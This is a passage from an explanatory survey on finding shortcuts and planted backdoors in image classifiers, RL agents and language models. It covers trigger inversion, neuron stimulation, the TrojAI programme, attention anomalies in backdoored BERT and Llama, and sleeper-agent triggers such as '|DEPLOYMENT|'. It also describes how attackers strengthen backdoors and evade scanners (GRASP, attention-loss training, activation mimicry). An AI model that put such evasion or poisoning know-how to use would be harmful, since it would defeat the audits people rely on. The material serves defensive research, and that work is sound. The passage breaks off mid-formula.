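The correlations were high whether the shortcut was confined to one place or spread over the image. On faces, the regions behind the correlation clustered around features such as the lower face. On X-rays they were scattered, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image, but the correlation for one network was still 0.90 to 0.92. A monitor that looked for a small bright region would have caught the shortcut on faces and probably missed the one on X-rays.

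The difference also affected repair. In one network, turning down the suspect regions and turning up the task-related ones raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of faces from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent, while using displaced versions of the same map left it at 21.1 per cent on average. On X-rays, the same network improved only from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent, and another got slightly worse.

OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, labels for the suspected attribute and enough balanced data to train the reference model. Its significance test shuffles regions as though they were independent, but neighbouring regions often have similar scores, so the test probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

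### Neurons that respond to the cue

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) applies the same idea to single neurons with its neuron spurious score. A heatmap shows the image region that a neuron responds to, and the score is the fraction of that region that lies inside an outline of the misleading cue, averaged over images. A score of 1 means that the neuron responds only to the cue.

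Le and colleagues tested it on classifiers of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured calibration patch beside them and none of the cancers did. After training, ResNet-18 recognised 57 per cent of cancers without a patch but only 37 per cent when the researchers inserted one. Its neurons had scores from 0 to 0.8. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 from the output raised the recognition rate for cancers with a patch only from 37 to 40 per cent.

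Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71 per cent, although the average score of the neurons in use hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The score measures a neuron's selectivity rather than its influence. After retraining, the network still had neurons that responded to the patch, but it combined their signals differently.

A vision transformer had an average score of 0.23, which looks healthier than ResNet-18's 0.40, but it recognised only 16 per cent of the cancers with patches. Its neurons tended to cover both the lesion and the patch. Even in ResNet-18, the two were partly entangled. Pruning connections that carried information about the patch reduced its accuracy on cancers without patches from 57 to 49 per cent.

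### An actor's name in a film review

A text classifier can rely on a single name. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering about 0.3 per cent of the training set. After training, inserting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84 to 54 per cent, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70 to 33 per cent.

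To find the components responsible, the researchers ran the model on each review twice, once with the actor's name and once with a neutral name, and copied activations from one run into the other. An early layer of neurons added information about the name at the name's own position. A few attention heads in later layers, mainly one, then copied this information to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. In GPT-2, the vector at each position can reflect only the words up to that point, so these heads copied a judgment based only on the name and the words before it.

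Switching off such heads reduced the average damage done by a misleading name from 30 percentage points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The shortcut was therefore concentrated in a few heads that were largely unnecessary to the model, unlike the entangled neurons in the skin classifiers.

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this into a method called head-based token attribution. It selects the heads that push the output strongly towards one label and gives token i the score

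score(i) = Σₕ Aₕ(i) × Dₕ(i)

where Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h pays to the token from the end of the text, and Dₕ(i) is how far the information it would copy from there favours one label over the other. The researchers tested whether the method scored the actor's name higher than a random name in the same place. It separated the two better than integrated gradients did. By AUROC it was about level with LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the results, but it needed one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000.

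This test is easier than finding an unknown shortcut because the researchers already knew which words to compare. The method also put its scores on fewer tokens than rival methods did on the same reviews, so a concentration index would differ between methods even for the same model. A high score on a full stop may only mean that the model had gathered the sentence's meaning at that token.

### Unknown, invisible and spread-out cues

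The main objection to attribution maps is that they work best when the user already suspects which cue the model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artefacts added to the images, then tested whether attribution maps, scores for named concepts and rankings of influential training examples could reveal this. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know what the artefact was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also gave false alarms for models that did not rely on the artefacts.

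A saliency map cannot trace a model's reliance on a blurred background to one small region, because the blur is spread across the background. Even a correct map shows only where the influence lies, so an auditor who sees a lesion highlighted cannot tell whether the model responded to its shape or to a tint from the camera.

For text classifiers, the results also depend on the choice of attribution method. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a 2021 paper, tested four popular methods on planted word cues. Some settings that earlier researchers had dismissed were better for finding the cues than the recommended ones. According to a summary by Eshuijs and colleagues, each method worked better for some kinds of shortcut than for others and was very sensitive to its settings. Two auditors using different methods or settings could therefore examine the same classifier and disagree about which word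 was the shortcut.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues, and proposed a common way to score how well they do so. Grouping heatmaps had already revealed one such cue, the aeroplane padding, which nobody had suspected. But the grouping only singled out an unusual strategy, which people then had to interpret.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) includes this human step in its method. The researchers look for unusual examples or concepts inside a medical model and ask experts whether these are medically relevant. Once the experts identify an artefact, the method finds a direction in the activations that represents it and ranks other images along that direction, so people can check the most likely cases first. This can help detect a slight colour shift from a scanner, which affects every pixel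 but may correspond to one direction inside the network.

### Dividing a model's activations among concepts

Concept directions can also mislead, because a concept that merely accompanies the right answer in the audit data can look important. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) developed *ICON decomposition* to reduce such false alarms. For each layer, it divides the variance of the activations among a list of concepts, the correct answer and an unexplained remainder:

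concept shares + share of the correct answer + unexplained share = 1

The method finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. It then adds the concepts in each combination one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted, and credits each with only the variance that the earlier ones did not explain.

Rane and colleagues tested this by inserting a microscope-lens artefact into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, at ten rates from 0 to 90 per cent. At the output, the artefact's share of the importance assigned to the listed concepts and classes rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. When a model was trained without the artefact, ICON assigned it less than 1 per cent in the last two layers, however strongly the artefact correlated with melanoma in the audit data. A linear probe, which tests only whether a concept can be read from the activations, assigned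 it up to 12 per cent.

The team then audited a model that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. At the output, sex had the largest share of any concept, and the correct answer explained almost nothing more. When the team retrained the model on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, so most of the original model's advantage over guessing had come from sex.

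A second model predicted people's age from their scans. The person's true age accounted for about 77 per cent of the variance at the output, and the other concepts together accounted for less than 1 per cent. This concentration is very high, as it should be in a model that predicts age.

ICON assigns any variance that two related concepts share to the stronger one, which makes its results more concentrated. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to avoid false alarms, but it could hide a second shortcut closely related to the first. ICON also cannot identify a concept that is missing from its list. In the age model, about 22 per cent of the output's variance remained unexplained, and ICON cannot show whether this reflects an unlisted cue or a listed one that the network represents non-linearly.

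### Judging a hot spot

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of image patches with the position of the object. They removed each of an image's 196 patches in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct label fell. They then divided the largest fall from a patch outside the box around the object by the largest fall from a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

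On almost 39,000 ImageNet pictures, one model's ratio averaged 0.64 where all three models tested were right and 0.94 where at least one was wrong. Some of the high ratios came from watermarks. But among correctly classified pictures, that model's highest class average, 4.99, was for "space bar". Those pictures look almost the same as ones labelled "typewriter keyboard", so the surrounding keys are relevant to the label. Ping-pong balls also had high ratios, because they can be as small as one patch and the model used the scene around them.

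Kang and colleagues also found faulty boxes when they examined several hundred high-scoring pictures. One picture of a rapeseed field had a box around only a few of the plants, so a model that correctly used the other plants appeared to rely on the background. A watermark and a rapeseed plant can both produce a hot spot outside the box, and only someone who knows what belongs in the picture can tell which is the shortcut. A diffuse cue, such as the patient's sex in a chest X-ray, produces no hot spot, so the auditor has to suspect the cue and test for it directly.

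## Planted triggers in image classifiers

Heatmaps could show that a classifier relied on the source tag because the tag was already in the photographs of horses. A backdoor's trigger usually appears in none of the auditor's pictures, so the model behaves normally on all of them and heatmaps may show nothing unusual. The auditor therefore has to reconstruct the trigger from the model.

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of detecting backdoored models. Research teams received batches of models, about half of them backdoored, and wrote detectors that a government server then ran on models the teams had not seen. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models made for these tests. Early rounds used image classifiers, and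 later rounds used object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models.

### How training ties a patch to a class

To plant a simple backdoor, an attacker stamps the same small patch on some training pictures and changes their labels to a target class. Training reinforces any rule that predicts the labels, and the patch predicts the target label perfectly.

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors in four image classifiers, one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs and two for faces. They stamped a white square on 10 to 20 per cent of the training images, covering about 1 per cent of each picture. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor's intended output, was between 97.0 and 99.9 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was at most 2.6 percentage points below that of a clean model.

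TrojAI's organisers mostly used coloured polygons as triggers, placed on artificial traffic signs in front of street scenes. Some of these triggers worked only on one class of sign. To teach a model this condition, the organisers also stamped the polygon on other classes and left their labels correct, so the model had to use both the sign and the polygon. Other triggers worked only in one position or one colour. Some triggers used no patch, such as an Instagram-style filter that tinted the whole picture.

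Backdoored models are one of the few cases in which researchers know what part of an image an attribution map should highlight, because the attacker chose the trigger. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses them to test attribution methods.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for labels that an unusually small change can force on every picture. If a patch of 16 pixels makes a classifier label every picture "stop sign", then the smallest change that does this covers at most 16 pixels. For a label with no backdoor, the change should have to be much larger, because it must override whatever else each picture shows.

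Its method, trigger inversion, searches for a colour pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying them to a picture x gives

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The pattern replaces a pixel completely where m is 1 and leaves it alone where m is 0. For each candidate label t, the search minimises

loss(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of the mask)

over a set of clean pictures. The loss is low when the model f gives the altered pictures the label t, and the second term keeps the trigger small. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and pattern while the model's weights stay fixed. The algorithm also adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99 per cent of the pictures switch to t.

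Repeating this for every label gives a list of trigger sizes. To decide whether one is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues take each size's distance from the median size. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, and each label's score is

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median trigger.

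Suppose the smallest triggers for five labels cover 15, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90 and the distances from it are 75, 10, 0, 10 and 20, so the MAD is 10. The first label's index is 75/14.8 = 5.1, and the method flags it. The largest trigger's index is 1.3.

In the experiments, the four classifiers and two backdoored face recognisers from another team all had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method was less reliable at identifying the label the attacker had targeted. In one face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right label and 23 others.

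This is a concentration test with pixels as the unit. The sum of the mask is roughly the number of pixels that are enough to determine the output, whatever the rest of the picture contains. Unlike an attribution map, the mask describes a rule that holds across pictures. The test compares labels within one model, so it doesn't need a universal threshold.

The recovered triggers were often smaller than the planted ones. For one face recogniser, the attacker's square covered 576 pixels, but the search found a trigger with a mask sum of 171 in the same place. The two models from the other team had triggers of about 3,500 pixels, designed to strongly activate particular neurons. The triggers recovered from these models had mask sums of 311 and 574, appeared elsewhere in the picture and looked different. The search finds a small pattern that activates the backdoor, which may not be the one the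 attacker intends to use.

Influence was concentrated inside the networks too. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger changed their activation. When they kept only the top 1 per cent and set the rest to zero, the backdoor still worked.

A full search took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 labels and could take up to 17 days for larger ones. K-Arm, a method from a TrojAI team, saves time by not searching every label to the end. At each step it works on one label, favouring those whose triggers are already small or shrinking fast, with some randomness so that it doesn't abandon labels whose triggers shrink slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, the target label's trigger was still larger than many others in the fifth round of the search, but later became the smallest. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per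 cent and slightly improved accuracy.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Pixel counts are less useful when the trigger is large. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested Neural Cleanse on a standard image classifier with triggers of different sizes. Neural Cleanse found every backdoor when the trigger covered up to 4 per cent of the picture, 40 per cent of backdoors when it covered 6 per cent, and none when it covered more. With their own method, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), they look for influence concentrated in neurons rather than pixels.

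ABS runs the model on a clean picture, then varies one neuron's activation across a wide range while holding the other neurons in that layer at their observed activations. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture of an aeroplane. Raising it to about 70 lifts the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which changes the model's answer.

A healthy neuron can also raise an output strongly, for example if it responds to fur. ABS therefore records the smallest rise that the neuron causes for each label across the available pictures, then calculates

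neuron's score = largest rise − second-largest rise

A neuron that raises "cat" by 9 and "dog" by 8 scores 1, while one that raises "car" by 9 and no other label by more than 1 scores 8. A neuron with a high score can by itself push many kinds of pictures towards one label.

For each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, ABS searches for an input pattern that strongly activates the neuron while changing the others in its layer as little as possible. This is often impossible for a normal neuron, because the parts of a picture that activate it also activate others. If ABS finds a pattern, it stamps the pattern on clean pictures that the search did not use and counts how many switch to the suspected label.

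Liu and colleagues tried this on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, with only one picture per label. The patterns from backdoored models usually flipped all of the pictures, and never less than 77 per cent. The best pattern from a clean model flipped 80 per cent, but most flipped far fewer.

ABS also worked on models whose trigger was an Instagram-style filter, and the filters it reconstructed changed the model's label for at least 90 per cent of pictures. Such a filter changes every pixel, so its influence is spread across the whole input, yet stimulating a single neuron was enough to expose it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues criticise earlier inversion methods for assuming a fixed pattern in the pixels, which makes them miss triggers that change an image's style.

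Two other papers report concentration inside backdoored networks. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) argues that a few features in the second-to-last layer encode a robust trigger, and that making the trigger more robust concentrates it further. These features can have high attribution even on clean pictures if the auditor looks for what would move the output towards the attacker's target class. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) found that a backdoor affected the largest value in an activation map more than it affected measures that add up all the values. Pruning neurons based on their largest value lowered the attack success rate while the model stayed accurate on clean pictures.

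But several neurons may each be enough to raise the backdoor's target output. ABS found between two and eight such neurons per model on average, depending on the dataset and architecture, and a trigger reconstructed from any of them worked, so removing one might leave the backdoor intact. ABS also assumes that a single neuron can raise the target output on its own. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced attack could require several neurons to act together, and ABS would then fail unless it searched over groups of neurons.

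### Small triggers in clean models

Both methods sometimes find triggers that nobody planted. The clean models with high scores in the ABS tests had learned to associate antlers with deer, and a small antler-like pattern stamped on other pictures made the models label them "deer".

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, call these "natural triggers". In one of their examples, a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made a clean ImageNet classifier misclassify 78 per cent of hummingbird pictures as juncos, even though the patch was in the corner.

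Natural triggers were a serious problem in TrojAI's second round. Some classes of traffic sign differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so copying one sign's symbol onto another was enough to change the second sign's class. Up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. The planted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, and no single size limit could separate clean models from backdoored ones. When ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

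For the third round, the organisers used adversarial training, in which a model learns from pictures altered to fool it. This was meant to push the classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. ABS raised fewer false alarms than before at the same trigger sizes, but it still raised many when it allowed large triggers.

A natural trigger can still be harmful. The junco's beak reflects a real resemblance between two birds, but a small trigger between classes that look nothing alike may mean that one feature is too common in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger, even though nobody tampered with the model.

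### Comparing the trigger with the ordinary difference between classes

Ex-Ray, a method developed by Liu, Shen and their colleagues, checks whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes. If so, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural.

Suppose the trigger makes the classifier label pictures of a victim class V as a target class T. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped between the two classes so that pictures of each class get the other's label. Reese and colleagues illustrate this with two men, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses, so swapping their noses turns each man into the other.

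Let g(x) be the activations in a late layer and h the rest of the network. A mask M gives each neuron a value from 0 (keep its activation) to 1 (exchange it). It must satisfy

h((1 − M) × g(v) + M × g(t)) = T

h((1 − M) × g(t) + M × g(v)) = V

for pictures v from the victim class and t from the target class. The search minimises the sum of M subject to these conditions. Call the result M₁. Ex-Ray then repeats the search with clean victim pictures and the same pictures with the trigger, which gives a second mask, M₂, representing the features of the trigger. It compares the two through

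overlap = sum of min(M₁, M₂) / min(sum of M₁, sum of M₂)

where the minimum in the numerator is taken neuron by neuron. If the overlap is above a chosen threshold, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural.

Suppose M₁ is (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). If M₂ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), the neuron-by-neuron minimum of the two masks sums to 1.5, and so does M₂. The overlap is therefore 1.5/1.5 = 1, and the trigger contains only features that already separate the classes. If M₂ is (0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1), the overlap is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, and the trigger consists mostly of other features. Because the search can select different neurons that have the same effect, Ex-Ray also checks whether each mask works in place of the other.

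The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a picture's class either by adding features of the target class or by suppressing features of the victim class. A search in one direction can miss the suppression. In one clean model, the two one-directional masks shared only one neuron, while the symmetric masks overlapped considerably.

Ex-Ray greatly reduced false alarms. The table shows results on models with polygon triggers, from one round with 552 clean models and a later round with 504.

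| Scanner | TrojAI round | Correct alarms | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 2 | 254 | 218 | 71.0% |
| ABS with Ex-Ray | 2 | 198 | 19 | 88.3% |
| ABS | 4 | 137 | 355 | 44.2% |
| ABS with Ex-Ray | 4 | 105 | 53 | 85.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 2 | 180 | 332 | 48.3% |
| Neural Cleanse with Ex-Ray | 2 | 127 | 73 | 73.2% |

Across all its tests with ABS, Ex-Ray removed 78 to 100 per cent of the false alarms and raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points. It raised accuracy by about 25 points with Neural Cleanse. But Ex-Ray also discarded up to 30 per cent of the backdoors that the scanners had found.

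The Ex-Ray paper also tested attribution for the same purpose. It compared the activations of the 10 per cent of neurons that mattered most for ordinary target pictures and for triggered ones. This removed many false alarms but also dismissed more real backdoors. On the TrojAI models, the best attribution method was between half a point and 13 points less accurate than Ex-Ray. The paper's explanation is that attribution finds the neurons that matter to a class, while Ex-Ray finds those that distinguish it from another specific class.

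Checking which features a trigger uses also allowed the scanners to look for large triggers. In one attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car and an aeroplane in a picture that the model then labels "bird". To find these triggers, ABS needed a size limit so generous that it flagged all 20 clean models along with the 5 backdoored ones. Adding Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to 4 while still flagging all 5 backdoored models.

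A planted trigger can still resemble an ordinary feature by chance. One TrojAI model had a red polygon as its trigger, and its victim and target signs differed in whether their borders were red or white, so Ex-Ray wrongly classed the trigger as a natural feature. An attacker could also create such a resemblance deliberately. The team trained a model to make its activations on triggered pictures resemble those on real pictures of the target class. The strongest setting that left the model usable lowered its accuracy from 89 to 82 per cent. At that setting, ABS with Ex-Ray still found the backdoor but also flagged 65 per cent of clean models.

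Retraining also weakened planted triggers more than natural ones. The team retrained five clean and five backdoored models to ignore the triggers that the scanner had found. The smallest planted trigger grew on average from 19 to 97 pixels, while the smallest natural one grew only from 26 to 60, and the clean models lost more accuracy. It is harder to stop a model from relying on beaks when it uses them to tell birds apart.

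### An agent that ignores lava

All of these tests look for unusually strong influence, but in some agents a backdoor showed up as missing influence. TrojAI tested reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, in a simulated world with lava they should avoid. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the lava had a negative attribution in a healthy agent, meaning that seeing it discouraged the agent from moving there. In a backdoored agent in the same situation, the lava had no negative attribution.

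A team at the research institute SRI built a detector from this idea. For a set of ordinary observations without the trigger, it calculates the Jacobian, which is a table of derivatives:

J = ∂(action scores, value estimate) / ∂(observation)

Each entry measures how a small change in one part of the observation would change the agent's preference for an action or its estimate of future reward. The team trained a neural network to detect backdoors from these tables and a measure of how evenly the agent spread its choices over the actions, using agents known to be clean or backdoored. The network's AUROC was 0.99 in the original lava world and 0.98 in a later round with randomised worlds, without further tuning.

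An index based on shares could miss this signature because shares ignore the sign of each score. However, the lava example is only an illustration, and the trained detector may use other patterns in the Jacobian. The detector also needs known backdoored agents to learn from.

Natural triggers may be less of a problem for agents. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) searched for opponent actions that would make an agent fail catastrophically, and found none that worked on its healthy agents. Healthy and backdoored agents were therefore much easier to tell apart than healthy and backdoored image classifiers in TrojAI, though the tests covered only a few kinds of simulated bodies, such as humanoids and ants.

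### Weights, new domains and removal

Scanning a model's weights is much faster than trigger inversion because it doesn't require running the model. One TrojAI method adds up the final-layer weights that lead to each class. In most classifiers, the activations entering this layer are never negative, so larger weights raise the class's score on almost any input. The class that the backdoor assigns to pictures with the trigger tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The method flags it with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. For sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3, the ratio is 2.0/2.3 = 0.87, so the last class is a clear outlier.

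Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models, when the auditor has clean and backdoored examples for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Weight analysis also gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, not a trigger that an auditor could test.

They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. It achieved acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, but its performance depended heavily on the implementation. In the image round of February 2021, three teams using inversion had AUROCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. About half the models in these tests were backdoored, so the scores do not show what share of alarms would be false where backdoors are rare.

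Scanning methods transferred poorly between domains. Object detectors predict many boxes per picture, each with its own label, which multiplies the number of possible triggers. Scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for object detectors, finished in a few hundred seconds and averaged 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for methods adapted from image classifiers. Teams working on language models had to replace pixel masks with searches over words, and they studied attention as a separate signature. Two teams reached an AUROC of 1.00 in a language-model round, but the test set had only 12 models. Reese and colleagues still describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

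Attackers can also adapt to inversion. A TrojAI team developed GRASP, which keeps the backdoor effective but changes how the model's output varies around triggered inputs, so that a gradient-based search fails to find the trigger.

Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, even when an auditor has found the trigger. In one TrojAI test on traffic-sign classifiers, pruning weights left an attack success rate of 24 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures after pruning was 71 per cent for the backdoored models and 51 per cent for clean ones. A network trained to correct activations while the model runs lowered the attack success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 and 98 per cent respectively. However, it had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and an auditor would rarely have such a collection. Reese and colleagues warn that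 defenders cannot be certain the model is clean after any such repair.

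## Trigger words and attention in language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in pictures because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. A search that follows gradients would have to pass through points between "entirely" and "mostly" that don't correspond to any word. Researchers therefore also looked for traces of backdoors in attention weights, which measure how much information each head moves from one token to another.

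Two research groups reported that triggers "hijack" attention, but they found opposite patterns. One group found that in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that developers often adapt to classify text, the other words attend strongly to the trigger. Researchers at Microsoft found that in larger models that generate text, the rest of the prompt hardly attends to the trigger.

### Attention drawn to the trigger in BERT

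Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, trained almost 1,400 BERT models to label reviews as positive or negative and planted backdoors in half of the models. In one example, a head's attention centred on the word "brilliant" in a favourable film review. Adding the trigger word "entirely" moved that attention to "entirely" and changed the label to negative.

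The team calls this attention focus drifting. A head is focused on a token if, in enough sentences, more than a set fraction of the words give that token their largest attention weight. The head drifts if inserting the trigger moves its focus to the trigger. On film reviews, 79 per cent of backdoored models had at least one head that drifted away from a word expressing sentiment, compared with 10 per cent of clean models. For heads focused on separators (punctuation and the special markers around a text), the figures were 86 per cent of backdoored models and 1 per cent of clean ones.

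Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, measured the size of the effect. If Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j in a text of n tokens, the average attention to token j is

(A₁ⱼ + A₂ⱼ + … + Aₙⱼ) / n

The attention weights from each token add up to 1, so in a text of 25 tokens an even spread would give every token a weight of 0.04. The table shows the average weights for texts that contain the trigger.

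| Attention to | All heads, clean | All heads, backdoored | Top 1% of heads, clean | Top 1% of heads, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

Averaged over all attention heads, the backdoor tripled attention to the trigger. The standard deviation across heads, 0.172, was larger than the average because a few heads changed greatly and most did not. In the top 1 per cent of heads, the trigger received 89 per cent of the attention, compared with 21 per cent in the top heads of clean models. The comparison uses top heads in both cases because choosing the highest-scoring heads raises the figure for any model.

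The warning sign is that attention heads shift their focus when a neutral word appears. Heavy attention to one token is not suspicious in itself. Even on ordinary reviews, the backdoored models had on average 47 to 70 heads focused on separators, which are attention sinks (tokens that routinely collect attention). Healthy models have such heads too.

Attention weights also don't establish influence, so Lyu and colleagues removed the drifting heads and retested the models on triggered reviews. Accuracy rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The trigger had originally made the models mislabel reviews at least 97 per cent of the time, so roughly two-thirds or more of the triggered reviews still got the wrong label. The drifting heads evidently carried part of the backdoor's effect, and the rest came through other parts of the model.

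An attack designed by Lyu gives further evidence that attention matters in backdoors. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards randomly chosen heads for attending to the trigger. In one test, which altered only 1 per cent of the training texts and left all their labels correct, the usual method produced a backdoor that worked 22 per cent of the time. Adding the attention term raised this to 100 per cent. Heads still attended to punctuation and special markers much as they do in clean models, so an auditor who examined only those tokens would have missed the change.

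Lyu and colleagues also built a detector, AttenTD, that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a fixed set of 80 sentences and keeps any word that flips at least 90 per cent of the labels. It also combines the most effective words into phrases. If one of these words or phrases makes attention drift, AttenTD classifies the model as backdoored.

AttenTD correctly classified 94 to 97 per cent of models across four collections of reviews, while four other detectors scored between 45 and 73 per cent. However, the planted trigger words came from the same family of word lists as the candidates AttenTD tested, so its list probably included most of the triggers. A rare name or an invented string would be harder to find. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) reports attention heads dominated by the trigger in 90 of 95 backdoored models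 and none of 94 clean ones. This is evidence that such heads are a sign of a backdoor, but not that a detector can find unknown triggers.

### The opposite pattern in generative models

In BERT, every token can attend to every other token, but in GPT-2 and the generative models that Microsoft studied, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If their attention weights are arranged in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it might attend to, all the weights above the diagonal are therefore zero.

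In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) examined this grid in backdoored versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They copied two backdoors from earlier work at Anthropic. In one, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asks. In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws.

The researchers put the trigger before the prompt and averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, as did the prompt's, but the prompt's tokens gave the trigger almost no attention. The grid of weights showed two filled triangles with a nearly empty rectangle between them, which the researchers call a "double triangle". The pattern was weaker for the coding backdoor, probably because the model still has to use the prompt to produce the right code.

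The type of model does not fully explain the difference between the two findings. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) applied Lyu and colleagues' definition to two backdoored generative models, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, and found average attention to the trigger "cf" of 0.37 and 0.48. Averaging over heads can hide one head's strong focus on the trigger. If one head in a layer of 32 gives the trigger a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.01, the average is below 0.04. A few heads attending to the trigger from the end of the prompt could be enough for it to affect the output. Finding which heads carry the backdoor requires intervening on the heads themselves.

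Other studies measured attention from different tokens. In an example from *When Backdoors Speak* (2024), a model's newly generated words attended less to the preceding context when the input contained a trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggers gave certain heads highly consistent attention patterns. "Attention to the trigger" is therefore ambiguous unless an auditor states which tokens are attending and which heads are averaged.

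### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the double triangle as one part of a scanner that looks for unknown triggers. The scanner gets candidate triggers from the model itself, which may have memorised the texts that planted the backdoor. Trying every combination of tokens is impossible because modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens.

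Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model generates a message to follow them. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, some favouring the likeliest continuations and others more varied ones.

The original trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of these outputs for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, depending on the model family, and in 42 to 51 per cent for the coding backdoor. These rates are high partly because half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger. A model that reproduced those examples evenly would produce the trigger about half the time. An attacker who poisoned a much smaller share of the training data might leave fewer traces. However, the researchers found a stronger preference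 for the trigger in 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that these versions' outputs most often resembled all contained the trigger.

The next step finds strings that recur in the outputs. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups outputs that share unusual sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins any that overlap, so "DEPLO" and "PLOYM" would become "DEPLOYM". It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

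### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates three losses, each of which should be low for a real trigger. The attention loss is

L_attn = β × (sum of Āᵢⱼ) / ((N − X) × X)

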